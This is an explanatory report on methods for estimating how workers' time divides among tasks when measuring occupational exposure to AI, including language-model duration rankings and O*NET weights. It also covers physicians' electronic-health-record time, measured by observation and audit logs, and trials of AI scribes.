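The quickest way to fill the gap is to ask a language model. For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory gave the company's model Claude each occupation's task list, asked how many hours a week a typical worker spends on each task, and then scaled the answers. Claude estimated that programmers spend 23 per cent of their time writing and maintaining code and 15 per cent analysing and rewriting programs. Tamkin and McCrory used these shares to estimate how much AI could raise productivity across the US economy.

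Anthropic tested Claude's estimates of how long tasks take, but not its estimates of how workers divide their time among tasks. For 1,000 open-source software tasks, Claude's estimates of duration had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. (A rank correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.) This is reasonable evidence that Claude can tell a long software task from a short one. It is little evidence that Claude knows how much of a programmer's week is spent on code, and no evidence about barbers or actuaries. Anthropic calls the time allocations "only approximate".

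Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried asking a model for durations. When they multiplied the answers by O*NET's frequencies, the total came to more hours than people work. They decided to ask only which of two tasks takes longer, and to calculate the durations separately. Their method, which covers 876 occupations, has four steps:

1. They convert O*NET's answers into times per day: seven for "hourly or more", two for "several times daily", one for "daily" and a fraction for anything rarer. They average these over the workers in the occupation.
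2. They show GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, every pair of tasks in the occupation and ask which takes longer to do once. The model has to ignore how often people do the task and assume that they have no generative AI. For work that spans many days, such as writing a book, "once" means a session of meaningful progress.
3. They discard ties, undecided answers and answers to which the model gave a probability below 70 per cent. They rank the tasks by how many of the remaining comparisons each one wins.
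4. They find durations that fit the ranking and fill a seven-hour day. The eighth hour allows for breaks and for work that O*NET does not list.

The last step uses linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best values that satisfy a set of conditions:

maximise: duration of the longest task − duration of the shortest task

subject to:

- sum over all tasks of (times per day × duration) = 7 hours
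- each task's duration ≥ duration of the next task in the ranking + a fixed margin
- no duration is below zero

A task's time share is the number of times a worker does it per day, multiplied by its duration and divided by seven. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues maximise the gap because they expect most occupations to include both very short and very long tasks.

### A three-task example

Suppose that everyone in an invented office job enters records "hourly or more", answers clients' questions "several times daily" and writes one analysis "daily".

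Under Bouquet and Sheffi's method, the yearly counts are 2,080 for records, 780 for questions and 260 for the analysis, or 3,120 in total. So records take 67 per cent of the time, questions 25 per cent and the analysis 8 per cent.

For the other method, suppose the language model ranks the analysis as the longest task, then a client's question, then a record entry, and that the margin is one hour. The day has to satisfy

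7 × (record) + 2 × (question) + 1 × (analysis) = 7 hours

The gap is widest when a record entry takes no time. Each of the day's two questions must then take at least one hour, which leaves at most five hours for the analysis. At these limits, records take 0 per cent of the time, questions 29 per cent and the analysis 71 per cent.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried a different objective, maximizing the smallest daily time spent on any task. With the same ranking and margin, a record entry then takes 0.3 hours, a question 1.3 and the analysis 2.3. Multiplied by their frequencies, these come to 2.1, 2.6 and 2.3 hours a day.

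| Weighting rule | Records | Questions | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task counts equally | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Bouquet and Sheffi | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| ONS scale | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, widest gap | 0% | 29% | 71% |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, most even time | 30% | 37% | 33% |

If AI can speed up only the analysis, the job's exposure ranges from 8 to 71 per cent across the rows, even though the workers' answers are the same in each.

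The zero for records comes from the equations. Shortening the lowest-ranked task always widens the gap, so the widest-gap version gives that task no time in any occupation. This matters less in practice than in the example, because occupations in the study have about 20 tasks on average, and losing the shortest may not change much.

The size of the margin matters more. With a margin of half an hour, the analysis takes 86 per cent of the day, and with an hour and three-quarters it takes 50 per cent. At two hours there is no solution, because the questions and the analysis would together need at least eight hours. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran into the same problem with real occupations. For 64 per cent of them, they had to drop ranking constraints, starting with the lowest-ranked task, until a solution existed. They don't give the size of the margin in the paper, but they have released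 their code.

A large margin has the benefit of leaving less room for choice. With a margin of an hour and three-quarters, the two objectives in the example give identical answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues similarly report that changing the objective made no substantial difference to the overall pattern of exposure in their real data. They also searched for the set of durations that differed most from their own while still meeting all the conditions. On average, it was 1.5 hours away, equivalent to moving about an hour a day from one task to another. That is a lot for a single task when the average core task takes only 0.38 hours a day, although they describe the range of possible solutions as small. Even a narrow range shows only that the conditions determine the durations, which will be wrong if the margin is wrong.

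### Which occupations move

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their time weights with the core and supplemental weights of the 2023 benchmark. Their ratings of individual tasks used a later version of the 2023 rubric, so their list of the most exposed occupations is similar but not identical to the original.

Counting tasks can overstate how much of a job is exposed to AI. AI could help massage therapists with tasks such as developing treatment plans, keeping records and referring clients to other therapists. These tasks make up 44 per cent of the weighted list but an estimated 16 per cent of working time, because therapists spend most of the day giving massages. The drop is proportionally larger for forest and conservation workers, from 29 to about 4 per cent. Their exposed tasks include keeping tallies of trees, but they spend most of their time on work such as felling trees and driving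 bulldozers.

For actuaries, by contrast, weighting by time raises exposure to 89 per cent, although only 37 per cent of their tasks are highly exposed. Those tasks include analysing statistics and calculating premiums, which are estimated to fill most of the day. Their less exposed tasks, such as negotiating terms or testifying before public agencies, take little time.

Weighting tasks by working time lowers measured exposure for most occupations and raises it for those already near the top. It also changes 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues class nine of the 11 that drop out as clerical or customer service work. Many of their replacements are analytical, including actuaries, statisticians, economists and computer programmers.

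| Occupation | Exposed share of tasks | Exposed share of time | Top 25 under time weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% | Enters |
| Judicial law clerks | 39% | 91% | Enters |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 88% | 90% | Stays |
| Telemarketers | 90% | 86% | Leaves |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 78% | Leaves |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 80% | 68% | Leaves |
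| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 76% | 80% | Leaves |
| Information security engineers | 75% | 82% | Leaves |

The departures from the top 25 are not necessarily good news for clerical workers, because four of the 11 occupations that leave score higher under time weights than before: bookkeeping clerks, information security engineers, brokerage clerks and desktop publishers. These four drop out because other occupations' scores rise more. The score needed to make the top 25 rises from 73 to 87 per cent, and telemarketers miss it by one percentage point.

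The paper's explanation covers only some of the changes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the quick transactions AI handles well, such as updating a record or processing a claim, take up little of the day. This fits insurance claims clerks, whose exposure falls by 12 percentage points, but not bookkeeping clerks. The authors also say that information security engineers leave the list because planning and collaboration, which AI does not speed up much, take significant time. Yet the engineers' exposure rises by seven points.

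Clerical work does become less prominent. Under the government's occupation codes, office and administrative support jobs fall from 12 of the top 25 to seven. But data entry keyers, payroll clerks and word processors remain, and credit authorisers and clerks join them. For someone advising a bookkeeper, the 80 per cent figure is relevant and the lost place in the ranking is not.

Bouquet and Sheffi used their shares to ask how much American work is exposed in total. Using GPT-4's ratings from 2023, they estimate that a plain chat tool could halve the time for tasks that make up 15 per cent of labour input. Tasks that would need added software make up another 42 per cent of labour input but 51 per cent of pay, because they are concentrated in better-paid jobs. The estimates cover occupations that account for about 65 per cent of the country's labour input.

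### How well the estimates hold up

To test their rankings, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recruited human resources managers, lawyers, secretaries, software developers and customer service representatives through an online platform. Of the 86 people recruited, 52 passed checks on attention, consistency and comprehension, leaving 10 or 11 in each occupation. Each person compared pairs of tasks from their own job, as the language model had done, and could then correct the resulting ranking.

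The researchers combined the workers' rankings and compared them with their own using Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau ranged from 0.50 for customer service representatives to 0.66 for human resources managers, so the two rankings agreed on roughly 75 to 83 per cent of pairs. The result was statistically significant in every occupation except customer service, where it narrowly missed. The model typically agreed with the combined ranking about as well as an individual worker did, even though each worker's own answers had helped to form that ranking.

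However, the workers weren't asked how many minutes each task takes, so their answers confirm only the order of the durations. In the three-task example, if the workers' order matched the language model's, tau would be 1 whether the analysis took 50, 71 or 86 per cent of the day. The test also covered only five mainly office-based occupations, which is narrow for a method that covers surgeons and forest workers.

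The frequencies were checked less thoroughly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues looked at the most and least common tasks in a sample of occupations and found their frequencies plausible. Dental hygienists, for example, clean deposits from teeth about six times a day and run community health clinics about once every thousand days. But O*NET's scale stops at "hourly or more", which the method treats as seven times a day however often the task occurs. A customer service representative who takes 50 five-minute calls a day spends more than four hours on the phone, but if the method counts only seven calls, they take up 35 minutes. The program could make up the difference by lengthening each call, but it has to keep calls short if they rank among the shorter tasks. This undercount may explain part of the decline in clerical exposure. Bouquet and Sheffi's scale has a similar limit of eight times a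 day.

The calculation also treats frequency and duration as unrelated across workers. If people who finish a task quickly also do it more often, multiplying the two averages overstates the total time spent on it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge this and say that no data linking the two exist at the scale of O*NET.

If both methods came close to real working time, they should agree. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their time shares with O*NET's frequency ratings, which supply nearly all the variation in Bouquet and Sheffi's shares. The two task rankings were significantly correlated in only 131 of 876 occupations, and in those the average tau was negative (−0.32). Frequency is one of the two factors in the newer estimate, so the estimated durations must largely cancel it out, with short durations for common tasks and long ones for rare tasks. Two indices described as weighting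 tasks by time could therefore rank a profession's tasks very differently.

The same comparison covered O*NET's other ratings:

- Importance did better than frequency. Its ranking of tasks was significantly correlated with the time shares in 504 occupations, with an average tau of 0.47 among them.
- Importance multiplied by frequency, for core tasks only, did best, with 575 occupations and an average of 0.61.
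- The division into core and supplemental tasks explained just 1.3 per cent of the variation in estimated time. Core tasks took 0.38 hours a day on average and supplemental tasks 0.25, a ratio of about 1.5 to one instead of the benchmark's two to one.

The time shares also had a rank correlation of 0.55 with those that Claude gave Tamkin and McCrory. This is weaker support than it appears, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the 70 per cent cut-off for the language model's answers partly because it gave the best match with Claude's estimates. The two language models may also make the same errors about how actuaries spend their day.

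Bouquet and Sheffi looked for support for their time shares in wage data. In principle, occupations where a few tasks take up most of the work could pay more or less than others. Bouquet and Sheffi argue that if this concentration reflects expertise, it should go with higher pay, mainly where the work is not routine. When tasks are weighted by time share, a typical increase in concentration goes with wages about 6 per cent higher, and the link weakens as work becomes more routine. When tasks are weighted by importance ratings, greater concentration goes with *lower* wages. The frequency answers evidently contain information about jobs that the importance ratings lack, but the wage results don't establish that this information is working time, since wages also depend on skill, bargaining power and who chooses which job.

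### When simple weights are good enough

The choice of weights hardly matters for some purposes, such as identifying the least exposed occupations. The 25 lowest are the same under Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' time weights as under the core and supplemental weights. If AI can't help with any of a job's tasks, the job has zero exposure under any weights. However, one or two exposed tasks that take a lot of time can be enough to put an occupation near the top of the ranking.

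The skills associated with exposure barely change either. Switching from core and supplemental weights to time weights lowers the correlation between an occupation's exposure and its need for reading comprehension from 0.78 to 0.76. The correlation falls from 0.76 to 0.73 for writing and from 0.57 to 0.56 for programming. A researcher who wants to know whether AI mainly affects jobs that involve reading and writing can use the simpler weights, which don't rely on a language model's estimates of how long tasks take.

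The simple weights fail for questions about a particular profession. An actuarial employer would plan very differently for 37 per cent exposure than for 89 per cent, as would a training college for massage therapists for 44 per cent rather than 16. For massage therapists, the time-based figure of 16 per cent is more plausible, because massage clearly fills most of their day. There is no similar common knowledge against which to check the actuaries' 89 per cent, which depends on O*NET's broad frequency categories, a language model's estimates of which tasks take longer and a margin that the researchers chose.

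Bouquet and Sheffi's first priority for future work is to check durations against time-use data. General time-use surveys are too coarse for that, so the check has to rely on studies of single professions, such as those in which observers timed doctors through the working day.

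## Office-based doctors: direct observation and software logs

Office-based doctors are among the few professionals whose working time researchers have measured through both direct observation and software logs. Both methods show that doctors spend several hours a day on the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' charts. O*NET's task list for family physicians has one core task about keeping those records.

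### One working day with 57 physicians

Christine Sinsky and colleagues ran the best-known observational study, *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (2016). Ambulatory practice means care for patients who are not staying in hospital. Observers followed 57 physicians in family medicine, internal medicine, cardiology and orthopedics across four US states. They recorded 430 office hours, or about seven and a half hours per doctor.

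The study divided the time into direct clinical face time with patients, EHR and desk work, administrative tasks, and other tasks. Face time took 27.0 per cent of the office day, and EHR and desk work took 49.2 per cent, or about an hour and fifty minutes for every hour of face time.

While doctors were in the examination room with patients, 52.9 per cent of their time went to face time and 37.0 per cent to EHR and desk work. Face time took up 27.0 per cent of the whole day, so if all of it happened in the examination room, doctors spent about 51 per cent of the day there (27.0 / 0.529). Desk work in the room then took up about 19 per cent of the day (0.370 × 51), and desk work elsewhere about 30 per cent. By this rough estimate, a study limited to consultations would have missed most of the desk work.

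Twenty-one of the doctors also kept diaries of their evenings and reported one to two hours of work each night, mostly on the EHR. Adding this to an observed day of seven and a half hours raises the share of desk work from 49 per cent to between 55 and 60 per cent.

### How observers classify what they see

*Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians* (Deeds, Hagan and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail how the study divided clinicians' work into categories. It covered 23 primary care clinicians, including doctors and nurse practitioners, at the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the US government's health system for military veterans. An observer watched each half-day session over a video call in which the clinician shared screen and sound. Whenever the clinician began a new activity, the observer selected it on a tablet, which recorded when the old activity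 ended and the new one started. Documentation meant typing, clicking, scrolling or dictating in the note for the visit. Chart review meant reading material such as earlier notes, test results and lists of medicines.

Doctors often do two things at once, but this method records only one. Deeds and colleagues counted any typing, clicking or mouse movement in the EHR as EHR work, even if the clinician was also talking with the patient. After three seconds without activity on the screen, the observer switched to recording "clinical care".

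The rule for classifying overlapping activities can change the result a great deal. In a hypothetical 20-minute visit, a doctor only talks with the patient for 12 minutes, talks while typing for six, and types in silence for two. Under the VHA rule, eight minutes count as EHR work, or 40 per cent of the visit; under a rule that puts conversation first, two minutes do, or 10 per cent. The overlap also matters for a forecast, because if AI took over the typing during those six minutes, the conversation would still take just as long.

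The three-second rule can cause the opposite error. If a clinician silently reads a test result for ten seconds without scrolling, most of that time counts as clinical care.

Deeds and colleagues observed 211 visits in 39 half-day sessions. On average, EHR work took up 35 per cent of in-person visit time and 46 per cent of phone visit time. The in-person share ranged from nearly 20 per cent to more than 50 per cent across clinicians. Its average is close to the 37.0 per cent that Sinsky and colleagues found in the examination room, although their category also included desk work outside the EHR.

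Between visits, the VHA clinicians spent another 54 minutes per session on the EHR. Deeds and colleagues put total EHR time at over two hours per four-hour session, but their averages for the observed visits and for the time between visits add up to only about 1.7 hours. They presumably reached the higher figure by assuming that visits filled the rest of the session.

### The effects of observers and volunteers

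People may behave differently when they are watched, which is known as the Hawthorne effect, and this could bias the results in either direction. A doctor may pay more attention to the patient and leave the notes until the observer has gone, which would lower the observed share of desk work. A doctor who wants outsiders to see how much paperwork there is might do more of it while being observed, which would raise that share. Deeds and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how closely their clinicians' behaviour matched usual practice.

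Volunteers may also differ from other doctors. The practices in the 2016 study were self-selected and high-performing. Such practices may have more support staff, in which case doctors elsewhere do more desk work, but their doctors may also spend more time keeping thorough records. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, funded the study.

The small sample is less of a problem for the overall average than for single specialties. Suppose the share of desk work has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between doctors. An average over 57 doctors then has a standard error of 15 / √57, or about two points, so chance would rarely move it by more than four points. For a specialty with 14 doctors, chance could move the average by about eight points. Recruiting more volunteers would shrink these errors but would not remove the bias from volunteering.

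The evening diaries are weaker evidence because only 21 of the 57 doctors completed them. Doctors with long evenings of paperwork may have been keener to keep a diary, or too busy to keep one.

The mix of men and women in a sample may also affect the measured workload. *Higher electronic health record burden among women physicians in academic ambulatory medicine* (2025) used EHR logs to compare the workloads of male and female doctors. Of the 22 VHA clinicians who gave their gender, 15 were women, so the VHA averages may be somewhat higher than those of a balanced sample.

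### How an audit log becomes minutes

In the United States, every certified EHR must keep an audit log of when users view, edit or print any part of a patient's record. Its purpose is to let hospitals check who has looked at the record. The log contains events, and a researcher has to turn them into minutes:

1. Sort each user's events by timestamp.
2. Calculate the gap between each event and the next.
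3. Decide which gaps count as work and which as inactivity.
4. Assign the working time to activities such as writing notes, placing orders or answering messages.
5. Add up the minutes and divide them by a common unit, such as days, appointments or scheduled hours.

For example, suppose a doctor opens a chart at 9:00:00, opens a test result at 9:00:40 and edits a note at 9:06:40. The gaps are 40 seconds and six minutes. If gaps longer than five minutes count as inactivity, the estimated working time is 40 seconds. With a ten-minute limit, it is 6 minutes 40 seconds. The log can't show which estimate is right, because the doctor may have spent the six minutes reading the result or talking to a nurse in the corridor.

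*Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 studies and found many different rules. Some researchers set a maximum gap of 30 seconds to five minutes. Others divided the day into blocks of one or five minutes and counted every block with any activity. The table applies these rules and the ten-minute limit to the same three events.

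| Rule | Time counted |
|---|---|
| Gaps of up to 30 seconds | 0 |
| Gaps of up to 45 seconds, 1 minute, 90 seconds or 5 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Any activity in a one-minute block | 2 minutes |
| Gaps of up to 10 minutes | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| Any activity in a five-minute block | 10 minutes |

Many researchers use ready-made figures from EHR vendors such as Epic and Cerner. Epic stops counting time after five seconds without a click, keystroke or mouse movement. Cerner counts the time between actions less than 45 seconds apart, as well as any minute in which keystrokes, clicks or mouse movements exceed a set number. Epic's limit would be too short for the three events in the example, but Epic also tracks keystrokes and mouse movements, which come much closer together.

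Vendors' figures make very large studies possible. *National trends in oncology specialists' EHR inbox work, 2019-2022* (2025) drew on data for all US oncologists who used Epic for outpatient care. But outsiders may not know exactly how a vendor calculates its figures. The studies in the 2022 review also used vendors' figures only for doctors and other senior clinicians. Nurses and medical assistants, who also spend time on records, appeared only in studies in which researchers processed the logs themselves.

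Assigning time to activities requires further choices. When a patient writes to ask about a blood test, the doctor might open the message, look up the result on another screen and reply. Vendors count only the time on the inbox screens as inbox work, so they exclude the time spent looking up the result. Some researchers count all the time between opening the message and answering it. Of the 37 studies in the review that reported time on specific activities, only 16 explained how they had assigned it.

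### Standard metrics

Sinsky and other researchers proposed seven standard measures in 2020. Five of them are durations: total EHR time, time on notes, time in the inbox, time on orders, and EHR time outside scheduled hours, or "work outside of work". The other two measure how far colleagues help with orders and how much undivided attention patients receive. *Cluster Analysis of Primary Care Physician Phenotypes for Electronic Health Record Use*, a study that included general pediatricians, expressed all five durations per eight hours of scheduled patient time:

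EHR time per 8 scheduled hours = 8 × (hours in the EHR / hours of scheduled appointments)

Expressing EHR time per eight scheduled hours makes part-time and full-time doctors comparable. A doctor with 20 hours of appointments a week and 12 hours in the EHR has 4.8 EHR hours per eight scheduled hours. The 12 hours include evenings and weekends but the 20 hours do not, so the EHR may take up less than 60 per cent of the doctor's working time. If four of the EHR hours fell outside scheduled hours, the doctor worked at least 24 hours, and the EHR took up at most 50 per cent of them. Using logged minutes as task weights therefore requires total hours worked, which the EHR log does not contain.

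Studies also define "outside scheduled hours" in different ways. Rule and colleagues found seven clock-based definitions, and others based on each doctor's appointments. They report that Epic's "pajama time" starts at 5:30 pm on weekdays. *Association Between Proficiency and Efficiency in Electronic Health Records Among Pediatricians* uses the same name for time between 7 pm and 7 am. A doctor who writes notes from 5:30 to 6:30 pm on a weekday therefore has an hour of pajama time under the first definition and none under the second.

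### How accurate logged time is

Few researchers have checked logged time against anything else. Only eight of the 102 studies in the 2022 review reported validating their measures, and most of those tested something other than time in the EHR, such as the length of a trainee doctor's shift. Two compared EHR time with what doctors reported, and one compared login time with screen recordings. Cerner had reportedly compared its measures with direct observation of 337 clinicians, but had not published the results.

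*Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* gives some of the most precise figures. Observers at Sutter Health, a US health system, recorded the times of certain events during 101 visits, and researchers compared them with the audit log. Between 72 and 76 visits had usable data on when the doctor logged in or out.

| Event | Observed time minus log time, mean (minutes) | Standard deviation (minutes) |
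|---|---|---|
| Check-in starts | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Check-in ends | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Doctor logs in | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| Doctor logs off | 0.3 | 1.9 |

On average, the log recorded the doctor's login slightly too late and the logoff slightly too early, which would make a session about half a minute too short. The median differences were in the opposite direction, so there is no clear bias. An error of two or three minutes would not be unusual for a single visit, but these errors largely cancel out over hundreds of visits.

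This is good evidence that the timestamps are accurate. It does not test the rules for inactivity, because a doctor can be logged in while examining a patient. Most concerns about these rules involve undercounting. Seventeen studies in the review warned that logs may understate EHR use, for instance when a doctor reads without touching the mouse, while six warned of overstatement. *System-Level Factors and Time Spent on Electronic Health Records* (2023) also says its figures are probably too low, because the system counted only active use.

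Logs and observers give broadly similar totals. *Tethered to the EHR* (Arndt, Beasley and colleagues, 2017) used both event logs and time-motion observations to study primary care physicians, and put EHR time at nearly six hours a day. The 2016 observations imply about 3.7 hours of EHR and desk work in the office, plus one to two hours at night, or roughly five to six hours. The studies covered different doctors, so the similarity doesn't measure the error in either method. But it makes it unlikely that the heavy load of desk work results from how the observers classified tasks.

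A better test uses both methods on the same doctors. *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* (2026) did this for 20 emergency physicians, whom observers followed for a median of 7.3 hours each. The event logs for the 19 doctors in the final analysis covered a median of 10.1 hours each, because they also included work after the observed shift. An observer will miss records that the doctor finishes at home, even if the observations match the log during the shift.

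### Recent levels

Time in the EHR has grown since the first of these studies. *More Tethered to the EHR* (Arndt, Micek and colleagues, 2024) followed 141 primary care physicians at an academic health system from May 2019 to March 2023. Weekly EHR time per full-time physician rose from 1,227 minutes (about 20.5 hours) in the year before the COVID-19 pandemic to 1,310 minutes (about 21.8 hours) in the study's last year. The later figure is 55 per cent of a 40-hour week or 44 per cent of a 50-hour one. EHR time per eight hours of scheduled appointments rose by 28.4 minutes.

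Times varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of 493 minutes (more than eight hours) a week in the first year. The doctors worked at a university, where many physicians divide their time between patients, teaching and research, so the figure for a full-time physician is partly extrapolated from part-time clinical work.

The inbox, which collects messages from patients and staff as well as automated alerts, takes more than 20 per cent of physicians' EHR time, according to *Assessment of EHR Efficiency Tools and Resources Associated with Physician Time* (2024). The paper also cites earlier studies that found between 33 and 49 messages a day. At 20 per cent of 21.8 hours, the inbox would take more than four hours a week.

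### The same work in O*NET's task list

The O*NET occupational profile *Family Medicine Physicians* lists 11 core and two supplemental tasks. Few of them neatly match the categories used in direct observation and software logs.

| Observed or logged activity | Place in O*NET's task list |
|---|---|
| Talking with and examining patients | Spread over at least five tasks, including diagnosing, monitoring, explaining and advising |
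| Documentation | Part of one task, "Collect, record, and maintain patient information" |
| Chart review | Mostly part of the task of ordering tests and diagnosing patients |
| Placing orders | Parts of the tasks of prescribing treatment, ordering tests and referring patients |
| Inbox messages | No task of their own |
| Billing and coding | No task |

A task list can give little weight to work that takes up much of a doctor's time, such as documentation. The 2023 benchmark counts each core task as 1 and each supplemental task as 0.5, so the 11 core and two supplemental tasks add up to 12. The core task of recording information also includes collecting it, such as by taking a patient's medical history. Its weight is 1/12, or about 8 per cent, the same as that of planning and running community health programmes. In the VHA study, documentation alone took about 55 minutes of an average four-hour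 session, or 23 per cent, with 21 minutes during visits and 34 between them.

Inbox work is harder to match to the tasks on the list. A doctor who answers a parent's written question about a rash may be advising a patient, explaining a treatment and prescribing a cream, all of which are on the list. But a rater who reads "advise patients" will probably picture a conversation in a consulting room, where a chatbot can save the doctor little time. The 2023 rubric classes work like drafting a written reply as directly exposed. Because the list combines spoken and written advice in one task, raters have to give both the same score.

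Observers can also miss inbox work. Deeds and colleagues observed VHA clinicians spending an average of 1.1 minutes per session on inbox alerts between visits. The clinicians also reported 2.4 hours of administrative work per workday outside their clinic sessions, which the researchers did not observe and which may be when the clinicians dealt with most messages.

O*NET does record the importance of paperwork in its ratings of general work activities, which are separate from its task ratings. *Family Medicine Physicians* rates "Documenting/Recording Information" 99 out of 100, just below "Assisting and Caring for Others". The page of the same name on My Next Move, the Labor Department's careers site, also lists Epic's software among the technology a family physician might use. An index that only adds up task scores leaves out both the activity rating and the software listing.

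The problem is also old. An O*NET page archived in 2012, *Family and General Practitioners*, listed documenting first among the work activities, and its recording task was worded almost as it is today. The list has no separate task for electronic messages, although doctors now spend hours a week answering them.

### Two scores for pediatricians

General pediatricians are a good test of exposure scores because their scores differ widely between two indices that use the same four exposure classes. They score 0.48 in the 2023 benchmark and 0.05 in the 2026 re-estimate by Mouchel and colleagues, one of the largest reductions among 923 occupations. Mouchel and colleagues cite the 0.48 as an example of a score that may overstate what AI can do.

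The benchmark's 0.48 is close to the 49.2 per cent of the office day that Sinsky and colleagues recorded as EHR and desk work, but the match is a coincidence. The two numbers measure different things, and none of the 57 doctors was a pediatrician, so the study does not confirm that AI could speed up about half of a pediatrician's work.

Because the benchmark gives half credit for tasks that need added software, different mixes of tasks can produce the same score. A score of 0.48 could mean that a chat tool alone would halve the time for 48 per cent of the tasks and that AI could do nothing for the rest. It could also mean that 96 per cent of the tasks are exposed, all of them through added software. In that case, lowering the credit from 0.5 to 0.25 would cut the score to 0.24, and giving full credit would raise it to 0.96, but neither change would affect the share of the day that doctors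 spend at their desks.

The score may also come from work other than paperwork. If raters treated pediatricians like the allergists in the 2023 rubric, whose prescribing counts as exposed, much of the 0.48 comes from diagnosis and treatment, which doctors do partly face to face with patients. An index could reach 0.48 without counting any paperwork as exposed.

The 0.05 has the opposite problem, because it leaves very little room for desk work, which pediatricians certainly do. *Pediatricians, General* lists the same recording task as the family physicians' profile, and *Characterization of Electronic Health Record Use Outside Scheduled Clinic Hours* notes that primary care pediatricians spend considerable time on EHRs during and outside working hours.

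Suppose that documentation takes 23 per cent of a pediatrician's time, the share in the VHA sessions, and that AI could halve the time it takes. In an index weighted by working time, documentation alone would contribute 0.23 to the score if a chat tool were enough, or about 0.11 if the saving required added software, which earns half credit. For the total to be 0.05, documentation could take no more than 5 per cent of working time with a chat tool or 10 per cent with added software, and AI could not help much with anything else. Pediatricians may spend a smaller share of their time on documentation, because a healthy child's check-up may need a shorter note than a veteran's appointment, but even the 10 per cent limit is less than half the VHA figure.

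One likely reason for the low score is that Mouchel and colleagues had their models classify each task by the part that takes up most of its time. Suppose every task in a practice takes 20 minutes, with 14 spent examining and talking to a child and six writing the note. AI that halves the writing time saves three minutes, or 15 per cent of the task. No task reaches the 50 per cent threshold, so the occupation's exposure is zero, although the practice saves 15 per cent of its hours. If the notes were a separate task, that task would meet the threshold, and exposure would be 30 per cent if it received full credit or 15 per cent if it received half.

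Mouchel and colleagues found signs of this in their own results. People use Claude for some tasks that the new index rates as unexposed, and most of these tasks involve some drafting or documentation but consist mainly of other work. They advise reading a low score to mean that AI has no way to halve the task's time, though it could still save some time. On that reading, 0.05 may be a fair answer to the rubric's question about each listed task, but it is a poor guide for a clinic that wants to know how many hours AI might free up.

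How far the 0.05 understates exposure depends on how much of doctors' documentation time AI can save. Documentation takes 23 per cent of the day, so halving it would save 11.5 per cent of hours. Cutting it by only a tenth would save 2.3 per cent, and documentation would then fail the 50 per cent test even as a separate task. Trials of AI note-taking tools have measured this saving directly.

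## AI note-taking: predicted and logged time savings

An AI scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then checks, edits and signs. Under the 2023 rubric, drafting a note from a recorded conversation would count as exposed through added software. Scribes allow a fairly direct test of that exposure score because researchers already knew how long doctors spent on notes, and several health systems have since compared the EHR logs of clinicians with and without a scribe.

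### What the logs recorded

The largest comparison, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (2026), covered 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems. Between June 2023 and August 2025, 1,809 of them received access to an AI scribe. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues compared the change in their EHR time with the change among the other clinicians over the same period. Before adoption, the adopters spent 2.68 hours on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. Adoption was associated with a reduction of 16.0 minutes, or 10 per cent, in that time relative to the other clinicians.

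At four of the five systems, clinicians chose whether to have the scribe, so adopters may differ from the rest in ways that affect their paperwork. Two randomised trials deal with this problem. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to use one of two commercial scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to work as usual. Over two months, time spent writing notes fell by 9.5 per cent among Nabla users compared with the control group. It fell by 1.7 per cent among DAX users, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

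Even the Nabla result is small when measured in minutes. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the average time spent on a note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. But the control group's time also fell by 18 seconds, which leaves a saving of 23 seconds attributable to the scribe. A doctor who writes 20 notes a day would save less than eight minutes a day.

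The other trial, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), found a larger saving. Sixty-six clinicians at UW Health in Wisconsin received a scribe in three waves, in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Time in notes fell by about 20 minutes (0.34 hours) per eight-hour day. All the participants had said they were willing to use the tool, and they used it much more than the doctors in Los Angeles did.

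Studies without a comparison group tend to report larger time savings. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) followed 310 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), one of the five systems in the largest study. Their documentation time fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour, or 39 minutes per eight hours. Some of that fall might have happened without the scribes. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a review, cites a group of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users' time in notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit, while non-users' time fell from 5.0 to 4.7. If both groups' times would otherwise have fallen by the same amount, more than half of the users' improvement was not due to the scribe.

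| Setting | Clinicians | Comparison | Visits with a scribe | Documentation time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five US systems | 1,809 adopters | 6,772 non-adopters | At least half, for about a third of adopters | 16 minutes per 8 scheduled hours (10%) |
| UCLA, Nabla | 238 across three groups | Random control group | 29.5% | 23 seconds per note (9.5%) |
| UCLA, DAX | As above | As above | 33.5% | No significant saving |
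| UW Health | 66 | Random start dates | 71% (median) | 20 minutes per 8-hour day |
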